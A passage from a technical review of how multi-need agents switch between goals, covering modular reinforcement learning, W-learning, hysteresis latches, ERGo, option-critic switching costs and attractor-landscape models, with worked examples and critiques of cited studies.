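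In their 2022 paper, Dulberg and colleagues hypothesise that pursuing one need provides exploration for the others. When hunger sends the agent towards food, the network for water gets data from places it would never have led the agent to. This is plausible, but four networks that start from different random settings might also produce more varied behaviour whatever their rewards are. A useful control would be to train four networks on the same merged reward and add up their values.

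The other experiment tested how the agents coped with a sudden change. From step 15,000 onwards, Dulberg and colleagues clamped one internal level at 20, far above anything the networks had been exposed to. They ran 50 agents of each kind. Before the clamping, the single network had been slower to settle and had overshot its set points early on. Afterwards, its other three levels were badly disturbed and showed no clear recovery, while the modular agent kept its other three stable.

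Much of this effect may come from the reward rather than from separate learning. The clamped level is 15 units from its set point, which adds 15⁴ = 50,625 under the root of the merged drive. Suppose one of the other needs has a deficit of 1 and the rest are at their set points. Before the clamping, the single network receives a reward of 1 for removing that deficit. Afterwards, it receives √50,626 − √50,625, or about 0.002. If the reward kept following the published formula, the single network lost nearly all its incentive to look after its other needs.

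This did not affect the modular agent. When a network has only one need, its drive equals the squared deviation, so the reward for removing a deficit of 1 stays at 1 whatever happens to the other needs. The clamped need's network receives no further reward, and its values should gradually lose their influence. A fair comparison would use a single network rewarded for the fall in the *sum* of the squared deviations (*n* = 2 and *m* = 1), since the four separate rewards add up to that fall.

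The exploration result is harder to explain this way. At the start, all four deficits are equal, and a small improvement in one gives the single network half the reward it gives the matching module. This difference in reward is much smaller than the one after the clamping.

The agent also loses little by switching between needs on the grid. During a ten-step walk from one corner to the next, each need loses 0.04 units. If the resources follow the standard formula for a normalized bell curve, the agent gains about 0.16 units per step at a peak, so it makes up for the walk in a fraction of a step. In the corridor, the agent loses a whole bite's worth on the same walk. A neglected need also can't end the run. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about which design would avoid dithering in a world where travel causes larger losses.

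The journal version, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extends the comparison to a variety of environments. It again reports that modular agents explored without outside prompting and were robust to change, and adds that they coped better as the number of needs grew. Its analysis attributes the robustness and the scaling to this exploration and to more efficient representations inside the networks. The choice of reward could also matter. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, if *N* needs have equal deficits, the merged reward for a small gain in one of them is proportional to 1/√*N*, whereas the reward to that need's own module does not depend on *N*.

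### Why adding up the values can fail

Suppose an agent has one learner for food and another for water. It can wait, or it can take either resource, which gives that resource's learner a reward of 10 and removes the other resource. Each learner uses ordinary Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.8, which values an action by assuming that the best next action for *that learner* will follow.

| Action | Value to the food learner | Value to the water learner | Sum |
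|---|---|---|---|
| take food | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| take water | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| wait | 8 | 8 | 16 |

The food learner values waiting at 0.8 × 10 = 8, because it calculates as if the agent will take the food on the next step. The water learner does the same for water. The agent cannot take both on the next step, but the sum of the two values counts both, so the agent waits. Its situation is the same on every later step, so it waits forever.

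*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) calls such a state an *attractor*. It arises because the agent finds the best future for each learner separately and then adds up their values, when it should find the single future with the highest total value. If the two resources are worth r₁ and r₂, the agent waits whenever the discount factor is above both r₁/(r₁ + r₂) and r₂/(r₁ + r₂). With equal values, anything above 0.5 is enough. Unlike Buridan's ass, which is stuck between two equal options, the agent waits because waiting has the highest score. Choosing at random between food and water when they are equal would therefore make no difference.

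Resources that stay in place can also keep an agent from moving if walking towards one means walking away from others. Suppose food, water and shelter are each two steps away, down three different passages, and reaching each one gives its own learner a reward of 1. Summed across the learners, waiting scores 3γ² and a step towards any one resource scores γ + 2γ³, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.8, waiting scores 1.92 and a step scores 1.82, so the agent stays where it is. At γ = 0.4, waiting scores 0.48 and a step scores 0.53, so the agent moves.

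In a straight corridor with two such resources, moving towards the one with the higher discounted value is always better than waiting. An agent that passes the two-resource test may therefore still freeze when it is given a third need.

Laroche and colleagues tested this in Pac-Boy, a small maze game with about 37 pieces of fruit, each worth 1 point, and two randomly moving ghosts that took away 10 points at every touch. Each piece of fruit and each ghost had its own learner, and the agent summed the learners' values to choose its moves. With ordinary Q-learning and a discount factor of 0.9, this agent did very badly. With a discount factor of 0.4, it scored highest of all the agents they tried, well ahead of single deep networks, which stopped improving at around 20 points.

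However, a low discount factor makes the agent short-sighted. A piece of fruit that the agent reaches on its tenth step is worth 0.39 at a discount factor of 0.9, but only 0.4⁹, or about 0.0003, at 0.4. When Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, the learners with the low factor could no longer detect distant fruit. Dulberg and colleagues' choice of 0.5 also gives little weight to delayed rewards. It suited the single network, but it probably also spared the modular agent the worst of the problem that higher factors cause.

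### Learning the value of what the agent actually does

In 2003, Russell and Zimdars proposed a remedy in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Each learner still has its own reward, but it learns with Sarsa, a method that values an action by what the agent actually does next. In the example above, the food learner no longer values a wait as if the agent will eat next when the agent actually waits again.

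| Updates while waiting | Value of waiting to each learner | Sum for waiting | Sum for taking either resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 16 | 10 |
| 1 | 6.4 | 12.8 | 10 |
| 2 | 5.12 | 10.24 | 10 |
| 3 | 4.10 | 8.19 | 10 |

After three updates the agent takes a resource. If it settles on food, the food learner then values waiting at 8 and the water learner values it at 0. The sum is 8, the true value of eating one step later.

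Russell and Zimdars report that this method leads to the best overall policy, whereas separate Q-learners do not. Laroche and colleagues give a short proof for one form of it. Let *a\** be the action with the highest sum in the next state *x′*. Learner *j*, with reward rⱼ and learning rate α, updates its value for action *a* in state *x* as follows:

Qⱼ(x, a) ← (1 − α)Qⱼ(x, a) + α[rⱼ + γQⱼ(x′, a\*)]

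Adding these updates over all the learners gives an update of the same form, with the summed value and summed reward in place of each learner's own. Since *a\** maximizes the summed value, this is exactly the Q-learning update of one agent that learns from the total reward.

Once its learners are correct, a modular agent has the same objective as a monolithic agent with the summed reward. The designer must still choose a common currency for the needs, because doubling every reward of the water learner doubles water's weight in each decision. The remaining benefits of separate learners are possible gains in exploration and learning speed, and a record of each action's value for each need. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues use separate values of this kind to explain an agent's choices as trade-offs between types of reward.

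The proof requires every learner to observe the full state. A water learner that receives only the distance to the pool cannot predict when hunger will take control, so its values may never settle. Laroche and colleagues point out that this problem undermines an earlier system that trained its learners with Sarsa on partial information. In Pac-Boy, each fruit learner received only the player's position, so the proof did not cover the remedy. The remedy still scored nearly as well at a discount factor of 0.9 as the ordinary method at 0.4, and it tolerated noise with a hundred times the variance.

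The ordinary method worked better for avoiding ghosts. Under it, a ghost learner assumes it will control the next step and can dodge, so it lets the agent collect fruit nearby. A ghost learner that assumes the fruit learners will stay in control keeps the agent further away. Laroche and colleagues got very good results using the ordinary method for ghosts and the remedy for fruit. Ghosts only push the agent away, so ghost learners alone cannot create an attractor. A designer who adds safety to a set of needs could reasonably use the ordinary method for it too.

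### Letting the learner with the most to lose win

In Mark Humphrys's *W-learning*, each learner proposes the action it rates highest, and the agent carries out one of these proposals instead of adding up the learners' values. Each learner also keeps a weight, W, for the current state, and the learner with the highest weight wins. This weight is the difference between the value the learner expected from its own proposal and the value it got when another learner won.

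The learner with the highest weight isn't always the one with the highest value. Suppose the food learner assigns a value of 10 to its own proposal and 9 to the water learner's, while the water learner assigns 5 to its own and 0 to the food learner's. The food learner would lose 1 by giving way and the water learner would lose 5, so the agent drinks.

W-learning also avoids the waiting trap, because it only takes an action that some learner rates highest, and neither learner rates waiting highest. It misses good compromises for the same reason. In the next example, the agent can go to a food patch, a pool, or an oasis with slightly less food than the patch and slightly less water than the pool.

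| Action | Value to the food learner | Value to the water learner | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| go to the food patch | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| go to the pool | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| go to the oasis | 7 | 6 | 13 |

An agent that adds up the learners' values goes to the oasis. W-learning instead follows the learner that stands to lose the most. The food learner stands to lose 10 and the water learner 8, so the agent goes to the food patch, and neither learner ever proposes the oasis. Russell and Zimdars argue that collecting the learners' values has advantages over designs in which the learners only recommend actions.

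Choosing the smallest worst loss is attractive if neglecting any one need could be fatal, because several minor needs can't combine to override an urgent one. Summing is better if the needs are moderate and many places serve several of them, provided that the learners use the remedy. Both methods compare numbers from different learners, so they depend on the scale of each learner's reward.

### Selecting actions and directions in the basal ganglia

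Animals probably use more than one arbitration rule. Girard and colleagues modelled two circuits through the rat's basal ganglia and used them to control a simulated robot. In the model, the dorsal circuit chooses between consummatory actions and the ventral circuit chooses the direction of travel. Each circuit normally inhibits all actions, and the robot performs the one whose inhibition the circuit reduces most.

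The robot collects "potential energy" in one kind of place and has to convert it into usable energy in another. It can only convert what it has collected, so the urgency of converting depends on both energy levels. If E is usable energy and P is potential energy, both between 0 and 1, the urgency of collecting is 1 − P and the urgency of converting is (1 − E)√(1 − (1 − P)²). When P is 0, the urgency of converting is 0 even if the robot has almost no usable energy left, so the robot collects first.

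The dorsal circuit is winner-take-all, because doing half of one consummatory action and half of another would be useless. The ventral circuit allows compromises. It has 36 channels, one for every ten degrees of direction, and the robot moves along a weighted average of the strongest ones. Opposite directions inhibit each other more than neighbouring ones do, so the robot is less likely to stop between two equal and opposite pulls. A forager that simply adds up the pulls does stop there. When the dorsal circuit selects a consummatory action, it also suppresses the ventral output, so the robot stands still while it feeds.

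Girard and colleagues first tested the robot in an arena where it could not see one resource while at the other. They ran ten trials of up to four hours with a robot that built a map and ten with one that could only approach what it saw. The robot with the map survived significantly longer. Both robots used the same selection circuits, so this result shows the benefit of the map, not of the basal-ganglia design.

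Two other experiments tested conflicts between needs. In one, the shorter route to potential energy led through a dangerous area. The robot tended to take the longer, safe route when potential energy was at 0.5 and the dangerous route when it was at 0.1. The difference was significant over 20 trials at each level. Danger counted as a fixed negative pull, so a strong enough need could outweigh it.

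The other experiment used a T-shaped maze with potential energy at the end of the left branch and both resources at the end of the right one. A robot that needed both favoured the right branch when it was the same length as the left or 1.5 times as long. When the right branch was twice as long, the left became more attractive. The largest-deficit rule and W-learning both miss this kind of compromise.

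The model depends heavily on hand-set weights. In the first experiment, some robots with a map died because the dorsal circuit selected feeding too far from the resource, so they stood still and couldn't feed. The same fault appeared in every early run of the T-maze. Girard and colleagues had to change the formulas for both circuits before they could run the test.

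## Keeping a goal and giving it up

The forager that ranks water above energy dies because it starts and stops drinking at the same water level. Rohlfshagen and Bryson (2010) studied this fault in *Flexible latching*, using simulated agents that must eat and drink to survive but should also groom each other and explore. The agents walk 2 pixels per step in a 600 by 600 pixel square whose opposite edges join. The level of each need falls by 0.1 units per step, and a bite or sip adds 1.1, for a net gain of 1 unit per step. Hunger and thirst have equal priority, grooming ranks below them, and an agent explores when it has nothing else to do.

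### Why a single threshold causes dithering

Suppose a need takes control when its level falls below 200 and gives up control once the level returns to 200. The last bite starts from 199.9 at most, so the agent leaves with at most 200.9. The extra 0.9 units last 9 steps, or 18 pixels, so an agent with one need could never get far from its food. An agent with two needs shuttles between food and water, which are 100 steps apart in this log.

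| Step | Place | Energy | Water | What it does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | food | 199.9 | 195.0 | takes 1 bite |
| 1 | food | 200.9 | 194.9 | leaves for the water |
| 101 | water | 190.9 | 184.9 | takes 16 sips |
| 117 | water | 189.3 | 200.9 | leaves for the food |
| 217 | food | 179.3 | 190.9 | takes 21 bites |
| 238 | food | 200.3 | 188.8 | leaves for the water |
| 338 | water | 190.3 | 178.8 | takes 22 sips |
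| 360 | water | 188.1 | 200.8 | leaves for the food |

The visits get longer until each one restores what the level has dropped since the previous visit, which takes about 22 bites or sips. At least one level is below 200 at every step, so the agent never grooms or explores. It is in no danger, because 200 units last 2,000 steps, but it spends five-sixths of its time walking.

### Strict and flexible latches

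A latch with separate levels for taking and giving up control has *hysteresis*, as does a thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20. Rohlfshagen and Bryson write δ for the lower threshold, φ for the upper one and ψ for a threshold between them, and compare three rules.

| Rule | Thresholds | When the agent stops serving the need |
|---|---|---|
| no latch | δ = ψ = φ | when the level is back at δ |
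| strict latch | δ ≤ ψ = φ | when the level reaches φ |
| flexible latch | δ ≤ ψ ≤ φ | when the level reaches φ, or when something interrupts the agent while the level is above ψ |

External events, such as food running out or a grooming partner leaving, can interrupt an agent, and so can a higher-priority need. Suppose δ is 200, ψ is 225 and φ is 300, and an agent's food disappears when its energy is 290. Under the strict latch, the agent walks to another source for the last 10 units. Under the flexible latch, it treats its hunger as satisfied and does something else. If the food had disappeared at 210, both agents would have looked for more.

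With either latch, an agent with 250 units of energy keeps eating if it was recently below 200, but ignores food if it was recently at 300.

### Calculating the thresholds

The lower threshold has to leave enough energy for the longest walk. Because the edges join, the farthest point is 300 pixels away horizontally and 300 vertically, or about 424 pixels in a straight line. This walk takes 212 steps and uses 21.2 units, which matches Rohlfshagen and Bryson's figure. With a single need, the lower threshold must therefore be at least 21.2. In one experiment they use 20 as the minimum, which is only enough for 400 pixels.

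A second vital need raises the trigger, because the agent may have to meet the other need first. In the worst case, both needs reach their triggers together, the agent goes to the most distant water, and the food is just as far from there. Its energy must cover both walks, which use 42.4 units, and the time it spends drinking. With a latch 5 units wide, drinking takes about 26 steps and uses 2.6 units of energy, so the energy trigger must be about 45. With a latch 100 units wide, drinking takes about 121 steps and the trigger must be about 54.5. A wider latch for one need therefore requires a higher trigger for the other. Each further vital need adds another walk and another refill.

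Rohlfshagen and Bryson's formula for the refill gives a number of steps, which they then add to an amount of energy. Multiplying the steps by the energy lost per step before adding them would make the units match.

The width of the latch determines how much time is left for other activities. A latch 10 units wide gives the agent 100 steps, since each step uses 0.1 units, but reaching a distant water source and drinking from it can easily take longer. The agent has spare time only if its energy is still above the trigger when it finishes drinking.

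The minimum width follows from the loss per step *d*, the net gain per step of eating or drinking *g*, and the number of steps between food and water *T*. An agent with no spare time alternates between the two resources. If it eats for *n* steps per visit, it breaks even when gn = d(2T + n), because it loses energy during two walks and one spell of drinking. This gives n = 2dT/(g − d). Between leaving the food and finishing its drink, it loses d(T + n) units of energy. The latch must be wider than this loss:

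φ − δ > dT(g + d)/(g − d)

In Rohlfshagen and Bryson's world, the right-hand side is about 1.22 times the loss on one walk.

### What the latches gained

Rohlfshagen and Bryson ran their main experiments in a controlled world with two sources of food and two of water. Each condition had 15 trials of 5,000 steps, with five agents and a trigger of 200. They counted the steps that each agent spent eating, drinking, grooming or exploring, but not those spent searching for or walking to a resource or partner. In some conditions, they interrupted each attempt to satisfy a need a fixed number of times, each time forcing the agent to leave its current source. The flexible latches in this table have ψ equal to δ.

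| Rule | Latch width | Interruptions | Eating and drinking | Grooming | Exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no latch | 0 | 0 | 886 | 0 | 0 |
| strict | 10 | 0 | 904 | 0 | 0 |
| strict | 50 | 0 | 957 | 454 | 1,414 |
| strict | 100 | 0 | 992 | 468 | 2,037 |
| strict | 100 | 1 | 1,040 | 468 | 1,119 |
| strict | 100 | 3 | 1,016 | 421 | 57 |
| strict | 100 | 5 | 1,027 | 1 | 0 |
| flexible | 100 | 1 | 991 | 481 | 1,723 |
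| flexible | 100 | 3 | 973 | 475 | 1,458 |
| flexible | 100 | 5 | 970 | 474 | 1,222 |

The agents spend roughly the same time eating and drinking under every rule. Each need loses 500 units over 5,000 steps, and replacing them takes about 455 bites or sips. The rules differ in how far the agents have to walk to get food and drink.

The minimum width explains where the strict latch fails. Under this latch, an agent that has to change source three times makes four walks to fill one need, so *T* is effectively four times as long. If each walk takes 150 steps, the latch must be wider than about 18 units with no interruptions, 37 with one, 73 with three and 110 with five. In the experiments, a strict latch of 10 never left time for grooming or exploring. A latch of 50 left time with up to one interruption, and a latch of 100 with up to three. The 150-step walk is an assumption, but it fits all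 these cases.

Raising ψ made the flexible latch less efficient. With five interruptions, the time spent exploring fell from 1,222 steps when ψ equalled δ to 495 when ψ was three-quarters of the way up to φ. This is probably because walking to a new source takes just as long whether the agent needs another 10 units or another 100. The agent walks less if it waits until the need is low and then fills it in one trip.

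Setting ψ equal to δ also makes the program simpler, since an interrupted agent only has to check whether the need is still below its trigger. Rohlfshagen and Bryson warn that this setting may not be best if interruptions are more frequent or the latch is narrower. An agent might then repeatedly leave a source with too little in reserve to do anything useful.

### When interruptions become fatal

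To test survival, Rohlfshagen and Bryson lowered the trigger to 40 and used a latch only 5 units wide. The "death rates" they report seem to be the average number of steps, out of 5,000, that an agent spent dead. An earlier version of the paper includes the agents' plan, in which a dead agent repeats a "stay dead" action.

| Rule | 1 interruption | 2 interruptions | 3 interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
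| strict latch | 601 | 4,551 | 4,551 |
| flexible latch | 0 | 861 | 1,143 |
| flexible latch with emergency threshold | 60 | 417 | 472 |

Agents with a strict latch that were interrupted twice died at around step 450 on average. Three walks of 150 steps use 45 units, which is all the agent has after filling a need to its upper threshold.

The emergency threshold lets hunger interrupt drinking, or thirst interrupt eating, when its level falls to 20. With two or three interruptions, it roughly halved the time spent dead, although the statistical evidence for this is fairly weak. With one interruption, the result was slightly worse, perhaps because each emergency adds another walk.

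Rohlfshagen and Bryson also tested the rules in a world where interruptions arose naturally, and no agent died. Sources appeared at random places, held up to 50 units and vanished when empty. Each lost 2 units per bite and regained 1 per step, so a single agent could take only about 50 bites before having to move.

| Latch width | Exploring, strict latch | Exploring, flexible latch |
|---|---|---|
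| 10 | 71 | 22 |
| 50 | 264 | 704 |
| 100 | 689 | 1,289 |

The difference at width 10 was not significant. (The caption of the original table gives ψ = φ for these tests, which would make the flexible latch strict. It is probably a misprint for ψ = δ.)

In the earlier version, Rohlfshagen and Bryson conclude that there is little pressure for extra mechanisms when opportunities are frequent and random. This seems true only of narrow latches, since flexibility nearly doubled exploration at a latch width of 100. But even with the flexible latch, the agent loses time at every interruption, and interruptions become more frequent as needs are added. Rohlfshagen and Bryson therefore recommend letting only a few high-level needs compete in this way.

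### Rising activation

A latch works well only if its thresholds suit the distances in the agent's world. In *Extended Ramp Goal Module*, Gaudl and Bryson (2014) propose ERGo, a mechanism that depends less on such details. They designed it mainly for video-game characters and based it on research linking goal switching to dopamine cells in the basal ganglia, where activity ramps up while an animal pursues a goal.

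In one example, a warehouse guard leaves a burning door to chase a thief. After the chase, the guard goes back on patrol while the door is still burning, because the signal that triggered firefighting has expired. ERGo avoids this by increasing a goal's activation while it waits and giving control to the goal with the most activation.

| State of the goal | What happens to its activation at each step |
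|---|---|
| waiting | rises by *i* |
| in control | rises by *i* × μ |
| urgent | multiplies by μ |
| achieved, with no stickiness left | drops to its lower bound |

The multiplier μ lies between 1 and 2, so the goal in control gains an advantage over the others. *Stickiness* is the number of extra steps a goal stays in control after the agent achieves it. It serves the same purpose as the gap between a latch's thresholds.

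Suppose *i* is 1 and μ is 1.5. Eating is in control with an activation of 20, and drinking is waiting with an activation of 4. If thirst becomes urgent, drinking's activation rises from 4 to 6, 9, 13.5, 20.3 and then 30.4. Eating's activation rises by 1.5 per step and reaches only 27.5, so drinking takes over on the fifth step.

The urgency rule has a flaw at low activations. When activation is below *i*/(μ − 1), which is 2 in this example, multiplying by μ raises it less than the normal rise would. An activation of zero stays at zero for as long as the goal is urgent. A designer should therefore set the lower bound well above zero, or add the normal rise before multiplying.

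Gaudl and Bryson compared ERGo with strict and flexible latches in a world much like the controlled one above. They used a trigger of 40 and an upper threshold of 44.5. Without interruptions, all agents survived, and those with ERGo explored more but groomed less. As interruptions increased from 0 to 20, agents with the flexible latch died at a higher rate than those with ERGo. With the flexible latch, the death rate overtook eating and drinking before one interruption per attempt, compared with two for ERGo.

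This result is hard to reconcile with Rohlfshagen and Bryson's survival test, in which agents with a flexible latch and almost the same thresholds spent no time dead with one interruption. ERGo also received an urgency signal when a need fell below the trigger. A fairer comparison would give the flexible latch its emergency threshold. Gaudl and Bryson acknowledge that a wider latch or a higher trigger might close the gap, but note that designers could tune ERGo too.

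ERGo keeps some fixed priorities. In the test, eating and drinking still ranked above grooming and exploring. *The extended ramp model* (Gaudl and Bryson, 2018) likewise presents the ramp as an extra layer on an existing system of priorities.

### Learning when to switch

An agent can also learn how long to persist. In reinforcement learning, an *option* is a course of action, such as "go to the pool and drink", with its own policy and stopping rule. The *option-critic* method learns both from experience. However, the learned options often shrink to a single step, so the agent chooses again at almost every moment.

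In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) discourage frequent switching by applying a fixed penalty, η, whenever an option ends. Let *A* be the value of continuing minus the expected value of choosing again. The learner makes stopping less likely when *A* + η is positive and more likely when it is negative. It therefore favours dropping an option only when continuing is worse than choosing again by more than η. This margin acts as a hysteresis band measured in units of reward.

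*Enhancing Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning through Change Point Detection in Time Series* (2025) describes the same effect but prints the adjusted term as *A* − η. With *A* defined as above, an agent implemented with this minus sign would switch sooner.

A fixed cost is difficult to choose, because a margin that barely affects one task can stop the agent from adapting in another. Leal, Melchiades and Ramos (2025), in *A Flexible Approach to Deliberation Cost in the Option-Critic Architecture*, instead let the cost shrink as an option lasts longer. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, object that an option's duration says little about whether it is still the best choice. They tie the cost to what the agent would give up by leaving:

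cost = max(0, value of the current option − value of the best alternative)

If eating is worth 10 and drinking 7, the penalty for giving up eating is 3. If the food runs low and the value of eating falls to 6, the penalty is 0 and the agent is free to switch. Ammoura and colleagues train a separate predictor to match this penalty. If they trained it to maximize reward, it would learn to predict zero, because any penalty reduces the agent's total reward.

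A latch keeps an agent eating for a while after thirst has overtaken hunger, whereas this cost reaches zero as soon as the two options have equal value, so it can't prevent dithering if the values keep crossing. The agent has to rely on the values themselves, which will be higher for staying if they correctly include the loss from walking.

Ammoura and colleagues tested the method on navigation tasks with a single goal, so the results are not direct evidence about hunger and thirst. In a grid of four rooms, their agent reached the goal in 19 steps on average, compared with 27 for an agent with no switching cost and 69 for one whose cost depended on duration. The slowest agent kept each option for about 27 steps, compared with 3 for theirs, so persisting longer with an option did not mean reaching the goal in fewer steps.

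They also used a game in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles, and changed either the goal or the obstacles after 250 episodes. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached the goal.

| Change | Episodes after the change | Fixed cost | Duration-based cost | Value-based cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goal moved | first 10 | 18 | 15 | 52 |
| goal moved | all 250 | 88 | 89 | 97 |
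| obstacles changed | first 10 | 87 | 74 | 100 |
| obstacles changed | all 250 | 99 | 96 | 99.9 |

The value-based agent's advantage just after the goal moved is large but uncertain. Each figure averages ten training runs, and the standard deviations for that comparison range from 27 to 38 percentage points. The agent had also succeeded more often before the change, at 99% compared with 93% and 95% for the others, so some of its faster recovery may come from having learned the game better.

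The method's main weakness is that the predicted cost can be out of date. Suppose an agent has learned a cost of 3 for giving up eating at a food source, which then runs out. If each update closes a tenth of the gap between the predicted and correct costs, the prediction is still 1.4 after seven updates, even if the values of both options are already correct. Meanwhile, the agent may keep waiting by the empty source. If the values are also out of date, the target for the cost is wrong too. A sensible safeguard would be to clear the predicted cost whenever the agent detects an interruption, much as the flexible latch drops a commitment.

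A minimum duration can also prevent premature switching. In *Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL*, Patil, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) trained agents that alternate between performing a task and returning to the start, and that can switch early when they are already competent at reaching the current goal. If the competence score were used directly as the probability of switching at each step, an agent with a score of 0.1 would switch after ten steps on average and could get stuck going back and forth. The researchers therefore required a minimum number of steps, after which the probability rises with time. Removing early switching altogether reduced performance modestly, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of the minimum.

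### Setting persistence in practice

For two equally important needs that drain at the same rate, a designer can set the thresholds as follows.

1. Measure the longest walk between resources, *T*, the loss per step, *d*, and the net gain per step while consuming, *g*. In the corridor, these are 10 steps, 1 unit and 9 units.
2. Estimate how often something interrupts each attempt to satisfy a need. For a strict latch with *k* interruptions, replace *T* with (k + 1)T in the next two steps. A flexible latch usually avoids these extra walks, but the trigger still needs a margin for interruptions that occur while the need is low.
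3. Make the latch wider than dT(g + d)/(g − d), which is 12.5 units in the corridor. A width of 30 leaves the forager a reasonable amount of spare time.
4. Set the trigger high enough for two walks and a refill of the other need, or 2dT + d(φ − δ + dT)/g. In the corridor this is about 25 after rounding up to whole sips, and a margin of 5 brings the trigger to 30 and the upper threshold to 60.
5. Start with ψ equal to δ. If interruptions often leave the agent with less in reserve than the next walk will use, raise ψ by the loss on one walk.
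6. Add an emergency threshold slightly above the loss on the longest walk, so that a neglected need can interrupt the other while the agent still has time to reach its resource.

With these thresholds, a forager that starts with the same levels as the dithering one, 40 units of energy and 42 of water, settles into a 50-step cycle of 5 bites, 5 sips, 20 steps of walking and 20 steps of free time. Neither level falls below 16.

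These settings need revising if the distances or the rate of interruption change. An agent that checks its surroundings only when it changes goals may miss such changes while it keeps its current goal. *The cost of commitment in option-based hierarchical RL* derives the best probability of ending an option from the penalty for making a new decision and the size of the errors in the agent's model, including errors that build up when conditions change unobserved between decisions.

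## Switching as movement between stable states

A latch keeps an agent eating by using two thresholds set by its designer. An agent can also persist without set thresholds if its motivational state moves like a ball on a landscape with a hollow, or *well*, for each goal. The bottom of each well is an attractor, a state that the system is drawn towards and tends to stay in. The agent looks for food and eats while the ball is in the eating well, and its goal changes to drinking when the ball rolls into the drinking well.

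### Two wells and two ways out

Jimenez-Rodriguez, Prescott and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for resolving motivational conflict via attractor dynamics*, give a formula for such a landscape. If eating is at position 0 and drinking is at position 1, the height at position ρ is

V = ρ²(1 − ρ)² + aρ² + b(1 − ρ)²

Here *a* is the urgency of hunger and *b* is the urgency of thirst. The first term creates two equal wells with a barrier between them. Thirst raises the landscape at position 0 and leaves it unchanged at position 1, while hunger does the opposite. The ball rolls downhill at a speed proportional to the slope, and random noise, which Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues call *arousal*, pushes it in both directions.

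The table gives the height of the barrier on each side when the agent has no hunger.

| Urgency of thirst | Barrier out of the eating well | Barrier out of the drinking well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 0.05 | 0.029 | 0.076 |
| 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.094 |
| 0.125 | none | 0.105 |

At an urgency of 0.125, the eating well disappears and the ball rolls into the drinking well even without noise. Such a sudden change in a system's stable states is called a *bifurcation*. Drinking then lowers the urgency of thirst, but the ball stays in the drinking well because a barrier now blocks its way back. Without noise, it returns only when hunger has grown enough to remove the drinking well.

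The landscape therefore has hysteresis, like a latch. In *Threshold Decision-Making Dynamics Adaptive to Physical Constraints and Changing Environment* (2023), the switching thresholds of an agent with two tasks are the points at which a stable state vanishes. *A dynamical system for prioritizing and coordinating motivations* (2017) adds feedback to a two-state system of this type, so that the value of a robot's task changes as the robot completes it. The robot then alternates between tasks in a stable cycle.

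Noise is the other way out, because a run of pushes in the same direction can carry the ball over a barrier that still exists. The average time before this happens grows exponentially with the height of the barrier divided by the square of the noise level. In one of their simulations, Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues set the noise level to 0.12, which gives a square of 0.0144. With no hunger or thirst, the exponential factor is e^(0.0625/0.0144), or about 77. Doubling the height of the barrier would raise it to about 5,900.

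This is why deeper wells give much longer bouts. At a thirst of 0.05, the drinking barrier is less than three times as high as the eating barrier, but the ball stays in the drinking well roughly twenty times as long.

The published formula for this waiting time is worth checking before implementing, because it has the height of the other well's bottom where the height of the barrier should be. With the formula as printed, noise would have no effect on the waiting time whenever the two wells were equally deep.

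### From bodily state to behaviour

The landscape is the second of four stages in the framework of Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues.

1. The *internal physiological state* holds the level of each need, which drains with time and recovers when the agent finds the resource. The agent compares each level with its set point, puts the result on a common scale from 0 to 1 and gives extra weight to dangerous extremes.
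2. The *motivational dynamical system* is the ball on the landscape, whose shape depends on the resulting urgencies.
3. *Behavioural selection* turns the ball's position into a tendency towards each goal. The tendency is 1 at the goal's own position and weakens with distance, either gradually or in a single step.
4. *Pattern expression* uses these tendencies to steer the agent, for example up a gradient of food odour, or to trigger a fixed sequence of movements.

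Their tests all used simulated agents. When the two wells were equally deep, noise alone made an agent alternate between the goals and spend about half its time on each. Animal behaviour researchers call this pattern *time-sharing*, and use *competition* for switches that happen because the rival need has grown. In another test, the agent had no hunger and Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues raised its thirst from 0 towards 0.125. With more thirst, it started drinking sooner and drank for longer, a pattern they compare with results from rats.

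Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues also simulated an agent that needed food and warmth, with the food in a cold area. The agent set out for the food and turned back several times before it was hungry enough to complete the trip. They interpret this as a trade-off between hunger and cold, but each abandoned trip took time and brought no food. They report no measure of how well the agent regulated itself compared with a simpler one.

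During this run, the two wells merged for a while and left the agent in an ambiguous state between its goals, which is a weakness of the formula. When hunger and thirst have the same urgency a, the height of the barrier is (¼ − a)², so it shrinks as both needs grow and disappears when both reach 0.25. (The condition in the 2020 paper gives 0.5, apparently because a square is missing.) Without noise, the formula amounts to switching goals when the other need is more urgent by a margin that depends on the sum of the two urgencies.

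| Sum of the two urgencies | Lead the other need must have |
|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.2 | 0.089 |
| 0.3 | 0.049 |
| 0.4 | 0.017 |
| 0.5 | 0 |

An agent with this landscape is least persistent when it is most deprived, so it is most likely to dither between goals when doing so is most harmful. A designer can avoid this by multiplying the first term of the formula by a constant, which raises the barrier and all the margins together.

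### Hungry and thirsty mice

Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, studied the same conflict in mice. They deprived the mice of food and water, held their heads still and placed two spouts at equal distances from their mouths. One odour meant that both food and water were available, and the mouse received about five microlitres of whichever it licked for first. On a third of the trials, a different odour meant that neither was available. The mice went through hundreds of trials until they had satisfied both needs. The food was a liquid, salted so that eating would do little to relieve thirst.

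Across 22 sessions with 15 mice, Richman and colleagues found that the mice made long runs of the same choice and then suddenly switched. This behaviour fitted none of the three simple strategies they considered: satisfying one need completely before turning to the other, serving the larger deficit until the two were equal and then alternating regularly, or choosing at random on every trial.

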